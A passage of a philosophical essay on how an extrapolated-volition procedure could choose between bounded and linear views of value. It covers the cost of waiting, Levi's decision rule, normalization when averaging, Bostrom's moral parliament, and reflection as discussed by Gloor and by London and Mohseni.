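Some of the spread in an extrapolation comes from decisions humanity has not yet made. In those cases, Yudkowsky wanted the process to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also wanted a young AI that found too much spread and contradiction to leave the problem pending rather than guess, and to call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down safely.

On a linear view, waiting loses value because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. A ship that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year, which removes about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the reachable volume. The table applies this rough calculation to Forethought's estimate of 20 billion galaxies.

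| Length of wait | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 3 or 4 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5.5 million | About 3,600 |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | About 3.6 million |

These losses hardly matter to someone who would be nearly satisfied with one solar system. They are also small on a linear view, at least as a proportion. If people have a 50% chance of reaching a near-best future, a million years of reflection would be worthwhile if it raised that chance to 50.01%.

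The calculation leaves out the starlight wasted during the wait and the effects on people who live through it. It also leaves out the risk that the civilisation destroys itself, which probably matters more. If that risk is 0.01% each year, a thousand-year wait reduces the expected value by almost 10% on either view. On the linear view, that is about half a million times the loss from delaying expansion. People with bounded values and people with linear values could therefore both agree to a long wait, provided it was safe.

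It is less clear what people would gain from more time to reflect. More time helps if they are missing an argument or a fact. It doesn't help in the same way if their conclusions depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, because reflecting for longer after hearing them in one order doesn't show that the order was right. Humanity would eventually reach a definite answer, but it would be definite only because history happened to take one path.

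Some choices also can't wait. If a gamble is available only until tomorrow, not deciding has the same result as refusing it. Yudkowsky wanted the process to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and its starting rules to avoid irreversible steps. Both principles count against a gamble that will probably leave nothing. A person with linear values could reply that letting the chance expire is irreversible too.

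### Acting on what the endpoints share

According to Arbital, an AI that follows extrapolated volition should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave the rest alone. If people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the toppings. If people seemed to agree about nothing, the designers should rethink their definition of extrapolation.

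Bounded and linear values can rank sure outcomes in the same order, and both favour reducing a risk when this requires no sacrifice. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if the person's beliefs and psychology don't determine a unique set of values. He thinks this is often harmless, since many of the details wouldn't affect what the person does.

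The two views agree much less about gambles. Given a choice between a sure 5*k* and a chance of 1000*k*, the linear view favors the gamble if the chance of winning is above 0.5%, while the bounded function requires a chance above 99.3%. At the 10% used in the opening example, choosing the sure 5*k* gives up 95% of the expected value available on the linear view, and choosing the gamble gives up about 90% on the bounded view. If the prize is a billion *k*, the linear threshold drops to 5 in a billion, so the views agree over a smaller range of probabilities as the prize grows.

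Pizza is also an easier case than a gamble, because everyone can have their own topping, but a gamble is either taken or refused. In another of Arbital's examples, which is closer to the gamble, two people want juice and you can bring only one kind. If there is no juice they would both like, you look for one that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin or something similar to decide who wins.

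Neither side is close to indifferent here, but there is still a case for tossing a coin between the sure thing and the gamble. The toss has an expected value of about 0.55 on the bounded view and 52.5 on the linear view, slightly more than half of the best available on each. A 50% chance of 100*k* may seem a natural compromise, but it does worse on both views, with values of 0.5 and 50. However, the coin is fair only before the toss, since afterwards one view's recommendation is followed in full.

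The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule for people who can't settle how much weight their different values deserve. As London and Mohseni (2025) explain in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, the rule keeps every option that is best under at least one possible weighting and discards the rest. In this case it discards the 50% chance of 100*k* and keeps both the sure thing and the 10% gamble. Because the rule considers every weighting, it doesn't need a common scale for the two views, but it also can't choose between the remaining options.

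Levi would then bring in second-order values to decide among them. A preference for reversible steps, for instance, might favour the sure thing. The endpoints could disagree about these second-order values as well. London and Mohseni also point out that some choices made in this way fit no value function. A procedure could therefore give definite advice without settling whether value is bounded or linear.

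### Averaging the endpoints

We could also weight each endpoint, perhaps by the share of runs that reach it, and average their values. Suppose the bounded endpoint has 90% of the weight and the linear one has 10%, and the choice is between a sure 5*k* and a 10% chance of a billion *k*. A billion *k* is worth a billion on the linear view and almost exactly 1 on the bounded one.

| Method | Sure 5*k* | 10% chance of a billion *k* | Weight the linear endpoint needs for the gamble to win |
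|---|---|---|---|
| Add the values as they stand | 1.39 | 10 million | 9 in a billion |
| Rescale each view to run from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.1 | 90% |

The choice of scale decides the result, as it did in the vote among ideal selves. Here it changes the weight required on the linear endpoint by a factor of 100 million.

There is a case for each method. The unscaled functions assign the same value to the first small gain, so adding them assumes that the two views agree about the first few happy lives and disagree about the rest. That seems natural, but it means that someone almost certain of a ceiling should still act as if there were none, and take the kind of long shot that the ceiling was supposed to rule out.

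Rescaling avoids this by assuming that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally on both views. But suppose cosmologists discovered that the reachable universe was a thousand times larger, with a correspondingly larger best outcome. Each galaxy would count for a thousandth as much in the linear part of the average, even though nobody's values had changed.

Forethought found it more plausible to give each view's values an equal spread, a method known as *variance normalization*. The result depends on which options are listed. If the list contains only the sure thing and the gamble, the preference between them is equally strong on both views, so the endpoint with more weight wins, and equal weights produce a tie. Adding extinction, the worst option on both views, breaks the tie. The difference between the sure thing and the gamble becomes 2.00 standard deviations on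 the bounded view and 2.12 on the linear one, so the gamble wins. The designer must therefore decide which options belong on the list.

### A parliament of endpoints

Bostrom's parliament would instead have delegates negotiate on behalf of the endpoints, with each endpoint given delegates in proportion to its weight. Arbital notes that delegates who care intensely about one decision can use much of their limited influence on it. For example, an animal-rights activist would not need to control the whole process to protect animals, because few other people would gain much from hurting animals.

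Like people bargaining, the delegates in a parliament have little to trade if the only decision is whether to take one indivisible gamble. Suppose that a randomly chosen delegate decides if the talks fail. If 90% of the delegates are on the bounded side, failed talks lead to a 90% chance of the sure thing and a 10% chance of the gamble. Any change to those odds that helps one side hurts the other, so the delegates have no reason to agree on anything else, and the decision is left to the lottery.

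Letting a random delegate decide also gives too much power to anyone who wants to do harm. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection in a 2023 addition to Arbital's page, and thinks it sufficient reason not to begin negotiations from that starting point. Suppose 1% of the delegates want to create a hell for everyone else, the other 99% would each create a heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the majority, a random choice is then worth

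0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would let the 1% control all the resources in return for a promise not to create hell.

The size of this problem depends on whether there is a limit to how bad things can be. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the random choice would be worth 0.98, and the 1% could demand very little. So the designer can't judge how safe the parliament is without a view on how bad things can be, which is one of the things the delegates disagree about.

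### Reflecting before acting

Perhaps people could avoid some of these conflicts by thinking harder about what they value before they act. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange and think that one person's gain is the other's loss. Then the two work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange is better for both.

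Someone acting alone can benefit in a similar way. Suppose a person values taking a new job at 10, before considering whether to work in the office or at home. On reflection, they realise the job would be worth 14 at home and 6 in the office. If they had thought the two equally likely, their original estimate was the correct average. But now they can choose to work at home and gain 4.

London and Mohseni prove that free reflection of this kind always has positive expected value under two main conditions. The person must be uncertain about what they will find, and their present valuation of an option must equal the average of the valuations they expect to have afterwards. If each round of reflection carries a fixed loss and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, they should stop when the next round's expected gain is smaller than the loss. With expected gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and a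 loss of 1.5 per round, they should stop after three rounds.

By reflecting, a person can also discover an option that is best on every value at stake, so they no longer need to weigh one value against another. For example, "take the gamble" might turn out to include a plan that keeps 5*k* safe and still has a 10% chance of winning a further 1000*k*. That plan is worth 105 on the linear view and about 0.994 on the bounded view, so it beats both original options on either view. London and Mohseni prove that such discoveries are possible in some circumstances, but a suitable plan may not exist.

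Their theorem is about making existing values more precise, which they distinguish from experiences that change what a person cares about. Reflection that turns bounded values into linear ones looks more like a change in values. Suppose a person with the bounded function must choose between the sure 5*k* and the 10% chance of 1000*k*. They think there is a 20% chance that reflection will give them linear values and lead them to take the gamble. By their present standards, reflecting first lowers the expected value of their choice from 0.993 to about 0.815, so they would rather decide now.

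The theorem doesn't apply to this person, because they expect to value the gamble more highly after reflection than they do now. Someone who is still undecided might meet the theorem's condition, if their present valuation of the gamble is an average of the valuations they could end up with. But averaging a bounded valuation and a linear one requires a common scale, so the person would first have to find one, which is the problem that made averaging difficult.

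### Choosing for oneself

Another response is to stop looking for a procedure that makes the choice. Gloor quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who doubts that idealized selves can provide an authoritative standard of value. A person can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and can choose how far to defer to various hypothetical versions of themselves. But in the end, Carlsmith says, "you must actively create yourself". On this view, someone who learns that they could develop either bounded or linear values still has to decide what to do about it.

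Gloor supports this by imagining what ideal reflection would be like. You might live in a mansion by a lake, with an AI adviser and simulated copies of yourself who read the same authors in different orders. You would still have to decide whether to enhance your mind, when to stop, and whether to reflect alone or with other people who might influence you. The setting could also subtly affect your values. With the outside world paused, there would be no emergencies, and Gloor suspects that people who feel no urgency are less likely to build their identity around solving urgent problems.

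More time and information might never make the right answer stand out. Gloor asks why someone qualified to make all these judgement calls before reflection begins shouldn't also form some moral convictions then.

One argument for keeping an open mind considers two possibilities. If careful reflection leads everyone to the same answer, a person who commits early may miss it. If it doesn't, no endpoint is more correct than any other, so the person seems to lose nothing by waiting. Gloor accepts this reasoning for people without firm convictions. Someone undecided between bounded and linear value has little to lose by reflecting further.

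He rejects it for people who already have a settled view that they find deeply appealing. A shared answer would matter to such a person because they would see it as the best account of doing good and would want to organise their life around it. Their current view already plays that role, so giving it up would be a loss. Suppose someone convinced that value has a ceiling thinks further reflection has a 10% chance of correcting a mistake and a 30% chance of changing their mind only because of the path the reflection happened to take. The wager treats the second possibility as harmless. If they consider it as bad as leaving the mistake uncorrected, they should keep their view.

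A critic might call it arbitrary to hold a conviction that other careful people will never share. Gloor replies with a comparison to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter have different ideas of what it means to be fit, and each can train accordingly without thinking that the other has made an error. The comparison works well for personal ideals, but less well for a ceiling, because people who disagree about a ceiling may have to make one decision about the same civilisation.

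We also can't easily tell whether a firm conviction deserves protection. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order of the cases affected philosophers who said they already had stable opinions as much as it affected others. Gloor acknowledges that our view of the moral options is always partly obscured, and that intelligent, decent people in the past failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. He advises most people neither to close their minds completely nor to defer completely to whatever reflection produces. Someone convinced that value has a ceiling could follow this advice by taking the opposing arguments seriously without promising in advance to adopt the result.

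### When the choice affects everyone

Choosing one's own values is a less satisfactory answer when the choice will govern a machine that acts for everybody. If the procedure returns both a bounded and a linear endpoint and the programmers pick one, they impose their own view of how much of humanity's future to risk, which extrapolated volition was meant to prevent. Leaving the choice to everyone else would bring back the problem of choosing a voting or bargaining rule.

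Arbital suggests that people who disagree about values might still agree on a method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron would both dislike a machine programmed with a compromise figure, but they might agree to build one that works out the mass by sound scientific reasoning. Such agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows the result, but people can already predict some effects of an idealization procedure. If they know that giving simplicity more weight tends to favour linear value, those who believe value has a ceiling have a reason to oppose the extra weight.

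There may be no single method of reflection to agree on. Checking facts and comparing two specific outcomes are fairly clear activities, but asking whether a second flourishing solar system *really* matters as much as the first is much vaguer. Two people who both want humanity to reflect on that question for a thousand years may have quite different processes in mind. Making the process precise requires filling in details that the word "reflection" leaves open.

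This doesn't make all procedures equally good. Nearly everyone would reject one that relied on false information or brainwashing. People also change their minds after years of reading, conversation and experience, and many are glad they did. But a designer could exclude every procedure that seems clearly defective and still be left with some that lead to a ceiling on value and others that lead to linear value.
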